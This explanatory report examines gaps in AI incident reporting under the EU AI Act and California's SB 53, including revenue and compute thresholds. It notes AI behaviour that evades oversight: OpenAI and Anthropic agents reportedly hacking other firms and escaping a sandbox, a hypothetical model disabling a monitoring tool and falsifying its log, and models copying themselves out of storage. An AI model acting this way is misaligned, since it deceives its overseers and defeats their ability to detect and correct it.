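# AI developers and models missing from EU and California risk reporting

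## What developers must report under the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

The EU AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) require some AI developers to report risks and accidents to government. The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI, and its duties for the makers of large, versatile models began to apply on August 2, 2025. SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is narrower and covers the most heavily trained models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and most of it took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers send SB 53 reports to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency, and EU reports mainly to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models.

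Officials can combine these reports to get a picture of the whole industry, but neither law covers every developer. Some developers fall below a threshold of revenue or computing power, some have not signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, and some work abroad. Others modify a model that somebody else released instead of training one from scratch.

### Training compute, general-purpose models and open weights

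An AI model covered by these laws is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model produces useful output, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten. The number 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times that. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, while ten thousand such chips would need about 116 days. Both laws use training compute as a rough stand-in for how powerful a model is, partly because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model.

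*Article 3* in the European Commission's text of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many different products. The same model might draft a contract, write software and answer questions in a bank's customer-service app. A model that only reads mammograms would not qualify. SB 53 uses a similar term, "foundation model", for a model with broad training data, general output and many possible uses.

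Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The difference matters for reporting because a developer can see how customers use a model it hosts, but not how people use copies they have downloaded.

### Why governments want one picture

If one developer reports that its model broke out of a test environment, an official can't easily tell whether the cause was a careless test or a problem in how the whole industry trains or tests its models. Breakouts at four developers within a few months would make the industry-wide problem the more likely cause, but the official can see that pattern only if all four report.

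*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws, opens with the Legislature's reasons for the bill. The Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. It wanted incident reports so that government could monitor and respond to new dangers. It also acknowledged that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future, and that further legislation might then be needed.

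*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma" behind the law. Policymakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Mandatory disclosure is meant to ease this problem by producing evidence in the meantime. The approach has spread, and New York and Illinois have similar frameworks.

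### The California channel

SB 53 applies to a frontier developer, meaning a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a foundation model with training compute above 10^26 operations, including compute for any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

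Every frontier developer, large or small, must report critical safety incidents to OES. Four kinds of event count:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

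SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

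The theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt as a result or the theft leads to one of the other three kinds of event.

The developer must file a report within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. On the OES form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved its internal use of a model. Developers may amend a report later. The law encourages but does not require them to report incidents with models below the frontier threshold. Members of the public can also file reports through the same confidential portal, which OES describes on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*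 page.

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, because a developer may use a powerful model to write code or run research for months before any customer sees it. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer proposes in writing.

Almost none of this information reaches the public directly. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request state documents, because the Legislature judged that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. OES may share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. It must restrict internal-use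 summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

Beginning January 1, 2027, OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about critical safety incidents. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) describes it as a published summary. Each report covers the incidents OES has reviewed since the previous one. OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public, so a report from the public is included only if OES reviews it.

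The Attorney General will produce a similar yearly report on disclosures from employees who manage these risks. A company may not retaliate against those employees for going to the Attorney General if they reasonably believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no incident has occurred.

OES may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then meet SB 53's incident-reporting duty by declaring that it will follow the federal rule and doing so, even if that rule doesn't require reports to California.

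Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. They must report critical safety incidents on the same deadlines as large ones, and they must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model. This report, which a California Assembly committee analysis calls "high-level", must give the developer's website and a way to get in touch, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluation. They must also publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The civil penalty clause, which sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, names only large frontier developers.

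### The EU channel

The EU Act's duties apply to the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act gives all providers of general-purpose AI models four duties. They must document how they trained and tested the model, and provide this documentation to the AI Office or national authorities on request. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights, architecture and usage information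 public, are exempt from the first two duties unless it is a systemic-risk model.

A general-purpose AI model is classed as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models or its reach gives it a comparable effect on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets this definition, a threshold one-tenth of California's. The provider must notify the Commission but may argue that its model does not carry systemic risk. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

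*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the extra duties for providers of these models. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. They must also track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

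A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU definition covers smaller events than California's. A chatbot's contribution to one user's death can be a serious incident in the EU, but in California the death would count only if it also involved tampering with the weights, loss of control, or a catastrophic risk.

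Article 73 of the Act separately requires incident reports for high-risk AI systems, a category of products subject to their own strict rules. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) treats these reports as distinct from the Article 55 reports on systemic-risk models, so a full EU count of AI incidents would have to combine both sets.

Article 55 sets no deadline in days. Those deadlines are in the code of practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose AI models, while the Safety and Security chapter is for providers of systemic-risk models. Signing the code is one accepted way to show compliance. A provider that does not follow the code must show the Commission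 that it complies by other adequate means.

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets four deadlines for a first incident report. Each runs from when the company learns of its model's involvement, and reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report.

- Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
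- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model's copying itself out of secure storage.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

The five-day category does not directly match any of the Act's four harms, so the code covers events that a strict reading of the Act might leave out. Signatories send an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. They also agree to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easier for users and downstream modifiers to report them.

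Under the code, companies also send the AI Office two other documents. The first is their Safety and Security Framework, which they must submit unredacted within five business days of approving it internally. The second is a Model Report, due before a model goes on the market, which describes the model's risks and what the company has done about them (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). Companies publish summaries of both, but only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Act's confidentiality rule covers incident reports and the other material that providers send, and protects trade secrets and source code in particular (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 78*). Article 55 has no equivalent of California's yearly anonymized report.

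The AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Who sends what to whom

| Who | What | To whom, and when | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | | | |
| Every frontier developer | Transparency report | Own website, at or before deployment | Yes, with redactions |
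| Every frontier developer | Critical safety incident report | OES within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger | No; anonymized yearly report from 2027 |
| Large frontier developer | Frontier AI framework | Own website, with a yearly review | Yes, with redactions |
| Large frontier developer | Summary of risk assessments of internal use | OES, every three months or on another agreed schedule | No |
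| Member of the public | Critical safety incident report | OES, at any time | No; in the yearly report if OES reviews it |
| **European Union** | | | |
| Provider of any general-purpose AI model | Technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
| Provider of any general-purpose AI model | Summary of training content | The public | Yes |
| Provider of a systemic-risk model | Notification of the model | European Commission | The Commission's list of models |
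| Provider of a systemic-risk model | Serious-incident report | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | No |
| Signatory of the Safety and Security chapter | Framework and Model Report | AI Office, before the model goes on the market | Summaries, where necessary |

### Four filters

An event becomes part of an official count only if it passes four filters:

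1. The law covers the developer.
2. The law covers the model.
3. The event meets the legal definition of an incident.
4. Someone notices the event and files a report.

Constantin (2026) wrote in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other firms and that the AI Office was investigating both companies, though lawyers disputed whether the Act covered the hacks. Herbosch (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the OpenAI incident, which involved the model-hosting company Hugging Face, was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

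SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is largely because a break-in that injures nobody and causes far less than $1 billion in damage fits none of the law's four kinds of incident, unless the model also deceived its own developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, calls the omission a mistake. Governor Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. In November the state announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

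The last filter is whether the developer finds out about an incident, because the reporting deadline in both places runs only from that point. Even a 15-day deadline has no effect if the developer never learns what a downloaded copy of its model did. The sections below cover three of the reasons reports go missing: the rules don't cover some developers, they don't cover some models, and developers don't notice some incidents.

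## California's $500 million revenue threshold

SB 53 requires less risk reporting from frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less. They must still report critical safety incidents to California, but officials learn very little else about their models, which may be as powerful as a larger company's.

### What counts as revenue

The test adds up the gross revenue of a developer "together with its affiliates", according to AGORA's copy of the law. Gross revenue is the money a company takes in from sales before subtracting its costs, so a developer with $600 million in sales and $3 billion in costs is above the threshold. Money from investors is not revenue, so a start-up that has raised $2 billion and sold nothing has none. SB 53 does not limit the test to AI products or to sales in California, so a supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would have to count its grocery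 sales.

An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that shares its controlling owner. An AI lab with $20 million in sales would be a large frontier developer if a $5 billion retailer owned it. The revenue of an investor with a small stake and no control would not count toward the lab's. SB 53 does not define control or set an ownership percentage, though, so it is unclear how the rule applies to a lab that depends on one big shareholder for both money and chips.

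The revenue test applies only to frontier developers. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post critical of the bill, cites an estimate that about 9,100 US companies had sales above $500 million in 2024. Those that have never started training a model using more than 10^26 operations have no duties under SB 53.

### Duties above and below the line

SB 53 requires incident reports and a basic transparency report from every frontier developer, though people often describe it as binding only companies with revenue above $500 million. Three business groups made this mistake while the bill was before the Legislature. In a joint letter reproduced in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet wrote that the bill covered models above 10^26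 operations "but only if" their developers had at least $500 million in annual revenue. The version they were discussing already required both kinds of report from every frontier developer.

| Duty under SB 53 | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Publish basic facts about each new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes | Yes |
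| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Tell safety staff their rights, and do not retaliate against them | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send OES summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns | No | Yes |
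| Face SB 53's civil penalties | No | Yes |

California gets only incident reports from developers below the $500 million revenue threshold. These reports describe something that has already gone wrong. They don't replace the framework and risk assessments, which describe what the developer thinks could go wrong and which capabilities it would treat as dangerous. The basic transparency report need not include this information either, because a developer can complete it with facts such as the release date and the supported languages.

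Even whistleblower protection may be weaker at a small company. SB 53 protects only employees who manage these risks, and a start-up with 40 engineers and no safety staff may have no such employees. California's general whistleblower law still protects the engineers if they report a breach of the law.

A smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks SB 53 but faces no penalty under it, though other California laws might offer a remedy.

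### Noticing incidents

A frontier AI framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. Smaller developers don't need a framework, and nothing else in SB 53 requires them to have a process for discovering incidents.

The gap is widest for incidents that injure nobody. For example, a model might switch off a monitoring tool during ordinary work and write a false log entry showing the tool as running. This is a critical safety incident only if the model was deceiving its developer and the episode shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Somebody has to notice the false entry, suspect deception rather than a software bug, and know enough about the model's earlier risk level to judge whether it has risen. A large frontier developer must have a published procedure for this, but an engineer at a smaller one may restart the tool and move on. The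 15-day deadline then never begins, and OES receives no report even though nobody has concealed anything.

A careful small developer may set up a procedure anyway. If it sells its model in the EU, it must track serious incidents under Article 55 of the AI Act, which has no revenue test. But if OES received no reports from smaller developers in a given year, it could not tell whether they had a good safety record or were not looking for incidents.

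### A start-up that earns $700 million

The test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company that passes $500 million keeps its lighter duties until the following January. For example, a start-up that begins training a frontier model in 2026, has no sales that year, and earns $700 million in 2027 would keep the lighter duties until January 2028.

| Year | Revenue that year | Revenue that counts for the test | Status |
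|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0 | $0 (from 2025) | Smaller frontier developer |
| 2027 | $700 million | $0 (from 2026) | Smaller frontier developer |
| 2028 | Not yet relevant | $700 million (from 2027) | Large frontier developer |

The start-up can sell its model throughout 2027 without publishing a framework or sending OES any internal-use summaries. If its sales rise by the same amount each month, it will take in about $108 million in December 2027, a rate of about $1.3 billion a year, and it will still be a smaller frontier developer at the end of the year.

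The start-up's new duties begin on January 1, 2028, and SB 53 gives newly large developers no grace period. Its new framework would have to cover the 2026 model, but the public report on that model could remain the basic one. A large frontier developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and the start-up would not be doing so if it kept selling the 2026 model unchanged.

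The lag also applies when revenue falls. If sales dropped to $400 million in 2028, the company would go back to the lighter duties in 2029.

### Which companies are below the line?

No public record shows which frontier developers have the lighter duties. SB 53 does not create a register, private companies seldom publish their revenue, and the basic transparency report need not state training compute. Readers cannot tell from that report whether a company is above or below the revenue threshold.

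According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the first model known to have passed 10^26 operations was Grok 3, released in February 2025. Its developer, xAI, was less than two years old at the time, but it is not a smaller frontier developer today. It now belongs to SpaceX, which has billions of dollars in revenue, so the affiliate rule puts xAI above the threshold regardless of its own revenue.

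The most likely candidates are start-ups that raise large sums before they have much to sell. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised billions of dollars by April 2025 without selling a product. Reflection AI raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open-weight frontier models. Both had the money for a very large training run, but at those dates neither had published its revenue or a training total above 10^26 operations. Without a compute figure, it is unclear whether either was a frontier developer.

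The business groups' letter gives a different example, the Chinese company DeepSeek. It quotes the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The group had named DeepSeek as proof that small companies can build influential and potentially risky models. The quoted passage gives neither DeepSeek's revenue nor its training compute. If DeepSeek's models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, SB 53 does not cover the company, and lowering the revenue threshold would not change that.

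There may be few smaller frontier developers for now because training is expensive. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, puts the cost of the most compute-intensive models at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and notes that a rule aimed at such models automatically exempts smaller developers. The rule will exempt fewer of them if training gets cheaper. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

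### From $100 million to $500 million

The July 8, 2025 version of SB 53 had no revenue test. It applied to "large developers", defined as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. This version included a finding that the threshold covered "only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars". By that reasoning, the compute threshold already served as a test of wealth. The enacted law omits the finding.

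The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue threshold at its hearing on July 16. Its analysis for that hearing, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), notes that the Working Group considered compute alone an imperfect way to decide whom to cover, and that the committee wanted to spare start-ups. Anthropic had used the same figure in a transparency proposal nine days earlier.

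Under the July amendments, a developer that earned $100 million or less was outside the reporting rules completely and did not even have to report incidents. Amendments of September 5 raised the line to $500 million and also created the two tiers. The effect depended on a company's size:

- A frontier developer with revenue of $100 million or less went from no reporting duties to incident reports and basic transparency reports.
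- One between $100 million and $500 million went from the full duties to the lighter ones.
- One above $500 million kept the full duties, although other amendments narrowed them.

The final bill gave California more incident reports and fewer risk assessments than the July amendments would have. The September amendments also removed the Attorney General's power to redefine who is covered. Instead, the Department of Technology conducts a yearly review and can only make recommendations.

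### New York and Illinois

Two more states will start collecting reports on January 1, 2027. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally defined large developers as those that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million on compute in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026 replaced this definition with California's $500 million revenue threshold and dropped a rule on models distilled from frontier models.

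Illinois followed with the same compute and revenue thresholds in Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), or July 7, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

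| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Agency that receives reports | OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Who must report incidents | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer |
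| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Revenue line for heavier duties | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Smaller developers have similar duties in all three states. Illinois requires a basic transparency report and incident reports from every frontier developer, according to Clark Hill's *Illinois AI Safety Measures Act*. All three states use the same revenue threshold, so even their combined reports would contain no mandatory risk assessments from companies below it.

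Unlike California, New York will require large frontier developers to file a statement of their ownership and contact details, and it will publish a list of those that have filed. If a company known to have trained a frontier model operates in New York but isn't on the list, it is either below the revenue threshold or has failed to file. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) places New York's fines for failing to report among the provisions for all frontier developers, whereas California's penalties apply only to large ones. Starting in 2028, New York will produce a yearly report of anonymized incident data.

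New York's RAISE Act exempts Empire AI, a public-private research partnership, and accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research. Cooley finds no comparable exemption in California's law.

A federal proposal could remove smaller developers from the reports. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026, would require a company to have more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the draft would also block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which would probably affect all three of these laws. If so, a start-up with a frontier model and no sales, which now has to report incidents to California, would no longer have to report them to anyone.

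### Does revenue measure the right thing?

The main argument for the threshold is the cost of compliance. A framework, regular risk assessments and a yearly review require legal, security and testing staff that a start-up may not have. Out of Control acknowledges that exempting smaller firms may keep the law from protecting incumbents, who can afford compliance more easily, and may encourage newcomers to attempt very large training runs. Anthropic argued in its letter supporting the bill that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and should not carry unnecessary burdens.

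Anthropic's point is true of small companies in general, but the revenue test affects only those that have trained a frontier model or started training one. Out of Control objects that a model of this size "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". The newsletter considers the risks small and does not favor the full duties for any developer, but it finds the exemption inconsistent with the Legislature's own reasons for the law.

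Before SB 53 had a revenue test, the Working Group also cautioned that thresholds based on a company's size could miss small but important developers while catching large companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. SB 53's compute test largely prevents the second problem, but the law does not solve the first. The business groups cited this warning to argue that the law should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. Their members include some of the largest technology companies, which would benefit if smaller rivals had the same costs, but that does not make the argument wrong.

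Economists also worry that a sharp threshold rewards companies for staying just below it. Out of Control compares the $500 million line with French rules that begin when a company reaches 50 employees. The incentive to stop growing is probably weak in California. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, or 0.2 percent of $500 million, and a company with that much revenue would usually lose more by turning away customers than by writing a framework.

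Outsourcing is a more plausible way to avoid the heavier duties. A bank with $20 billion in revenue could pay an independent lab with $50 million in revenue to train a frontier model. Because the bank does not control the lab, the bank's revenue would not count toward the threshold, and the lab would have only the lighter duties. California could argue that the bank "initiated the training" and is itself a frontier developer, but the law does not settle the point. The EU Act is clearer, because the bank would be the provider if it put the model on the EU market under its own name.

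The revenue threshold has not been central to the debate over amending SB 53. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training and to strengthen its cybersecurity rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Neither change would require smaller developers to produce a framework.

### Research spending as an alternative

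Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that a company's spending on AI research should determine whether the rules apply to it. An "entity-based" law covers companies with certain characteristics, instead of particular models or uses. Their sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They say lawmakers could choose a different figure or count only spending on compute.

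They argue that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, so lawmakers would not need to update the threshold as often. Some dangers also come from a company's conduct as a whole. A rival might steal a training method, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or several weaker models might be dangerous in combination. An entity-based law could also require disclosures at regular intervals, which would avoid disputes over whether an updated model counts as a new one.

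The two approaches would treat some companies very differently, as these invented examples show:

| Company | Revenue last year | Yearly AI research spending | Largest model | Under SB 53 | Under a $1 billion spending rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded lab with no product | $0 | $1.5 billion | Above 10^26 | Lighter duties | Covered |
| Lean lab | $100 million | $300 million | Above 10^26 | Lighter duties | Not covered |
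| Retailer with its own AI lab | $20 billion | $300 million | Above 10^26 | Full duties | Not covered |
| Company with many mid-sized models | $3 billion | $2 billion | Below 10^26 | No duties | Covered |

A spending rule would largely remove the delay in the start-up example, because a company planning to spend $1.5 billion this year would be covered this year. But if the rule replaced SB 53's tests entirely, the state would lose incident reports from the lean lab.

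Ball and Ramakrishnan address the objection that a company could split its research among subsidiaries to keep each below the line. They reply that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in banking, labor and bankruptcy law, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few frontier companies. SB 53 already combines affiliates' revenue in a similar way.

The more serious objection, in their view, is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. They concede that entity-based rules might then not be enough, though still necessary for the leading companies, and say they have no very good answer for the others. They suggest a second set of entity-based rules if only a manageable number of other companies have the capabilities, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure if the capabilities spread further.

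Spending may also be hard for an outsider to check. A regulator would need to know a company's plans and decide which projects count as advanced AI research. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends training compute, despite its flaws, as one of the best ways currently available to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny. Ball and Ramakrishnan also accept that a law could combine tests. If California classed a frontier developer as large when either its revenue or its research spending was high, the well-funded lab would have the full duties and the lean lab would still report incidents.

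## Models trained below the compute thresholds

A company with billions of dollars in revenue has almost no duties under SB 53 for a model it trained with 10^26 operations or fewer. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year were below that threshold, including some that had advanced the frontier. The EU's threshold of 10^25 covers more models, but changes in training methods are making both thresholds less effective.

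### Counting the operations

SB 53 adds together the compute for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change the developer makes. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring results more likely.

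A developer can estimate the total from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that peak it actually achieved. Suppose a company runs 20,000 chips for 60 days, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 40 percent of the peak. The run takes about 4.1 × 10^25 operations. The company then adds reinforcement learning before release and again in an update six months later:

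| Stage | Operations added | Running total | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 4.1 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning before release | 3 × 10^25 | 7.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Update six months after release | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.06 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The model becomes a frontier model half a year after customers start using it. The company may have become a frontier developer much earlier, because the definition of "frontier developer" also covers compute a developer "intends to use". If it planned all three stages from the start, it arguably qualified on the first day of training.

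The EU counts more kinds of compute than California does. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes compute used for any activity meant to improve the model before release, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, so a developer that uses 2 × 10^25 operations to produce practice problems must add those operations to its EU total but can argue that they don't count in California.

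The two systems may also differ on what counts as one model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, but SB 53 has no such rule. If a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and 2 × 10^25 more on each of two versions of it, each version totals 9 × 10^25 and the whole family totals 1.1 × 10^26. A company that counts the versions separately would therefore have no frontier model under SB 53, which sets its threshold at 10^26.

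### Why California's line is ten times higher

Both figures date from 2023. EU negotiators wanted a threshold that would include the strongest models then on sale, and the Commission said 10^25 covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report models above 10^26 operations, a level that no known model had reached. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California had already used the 10^26 figure in SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, and used it again in SB 53.

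The EU's compute threshold is only a presumption, whereas California's is part of the definition of a frontier model. A model's abilities therefore have no bearing on whether it counts as a frontier model in California.

Newsom criticized this kind of test in his veto message. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his warning that focusing on "only the most expensive and large-scale models" could give the public a false sense of security. The law he signed a year later has the same compute threshold as the bill he vetoed.

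### Anthropic's disclosure

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article about how AI companies might slow down together, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 had used under 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the article as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less" and reports a clarification on X that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Without that clarification, a reader might have assumed that Anthropic was counting only pretraining and that the totals under SB 53's method were higher.

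The article does not give a compute total for each model or identify which models were above or below the threshold, so "most" could mean just over half of the year's releases or nearly all of them. It is also unclear from the statement whether Anthropic counted the compute it spent on synthetic data, which matters for the EU total.

Replying to backslashN, the LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 through 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, were below California's threshold of 10^26 operations, while Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 were above it. He had previously estimated that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. If his new guess is right, that estimate was at least three times too high and wrongly put those models above the threshold.

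### One frontier model among several

A single model can make a company a frontier developer, but most of its duties extend only to its frontier models. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue sells two models, one trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and the other with 8 × 10^25:

| Under SB 53 | Model at 3 × 10^26 | Model at 8 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report at release | Required | Not required |
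| Catastrophic-risk assessment under the framework | Required | Not required |
| Summary of internal-use risks to OES | Required | Not required |
| Critical safety incident report | Required within 15 days | Encouraged |

Both models exceed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the company would have to report serious incidents with either one unless it had successfully contested the presumption.

The smaller model may well have more users, since companies usually charge less for models that cost less to run. If both models deceive the company's monitoring systems in the same way, and both episodes show the same increase in danger, OES is certain to hear only about the larger model's.

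SB 53 encourages developers to report "critical safety incidents pertaining to foundation models that are not frontier models", but three of its four kinds of critical safety incident refer to a frontier model, and the fourth depends on a definition of catastrophic risk that does too. Read strictly, the law does not allow for a critical safety incident in a model below the compute threshold. The sensible reading is that developers may report similar events, which OES could then include in its yearly figures. Those figures would be hard to interpret unless OES separated voluntary reports from compulsory ones.

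SB 53 uses the same definition in its whistleblower protections, which cover warnings about catastrophic risk only when the risk comes from a frontier model. An engineer worried about the smaller model would need to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

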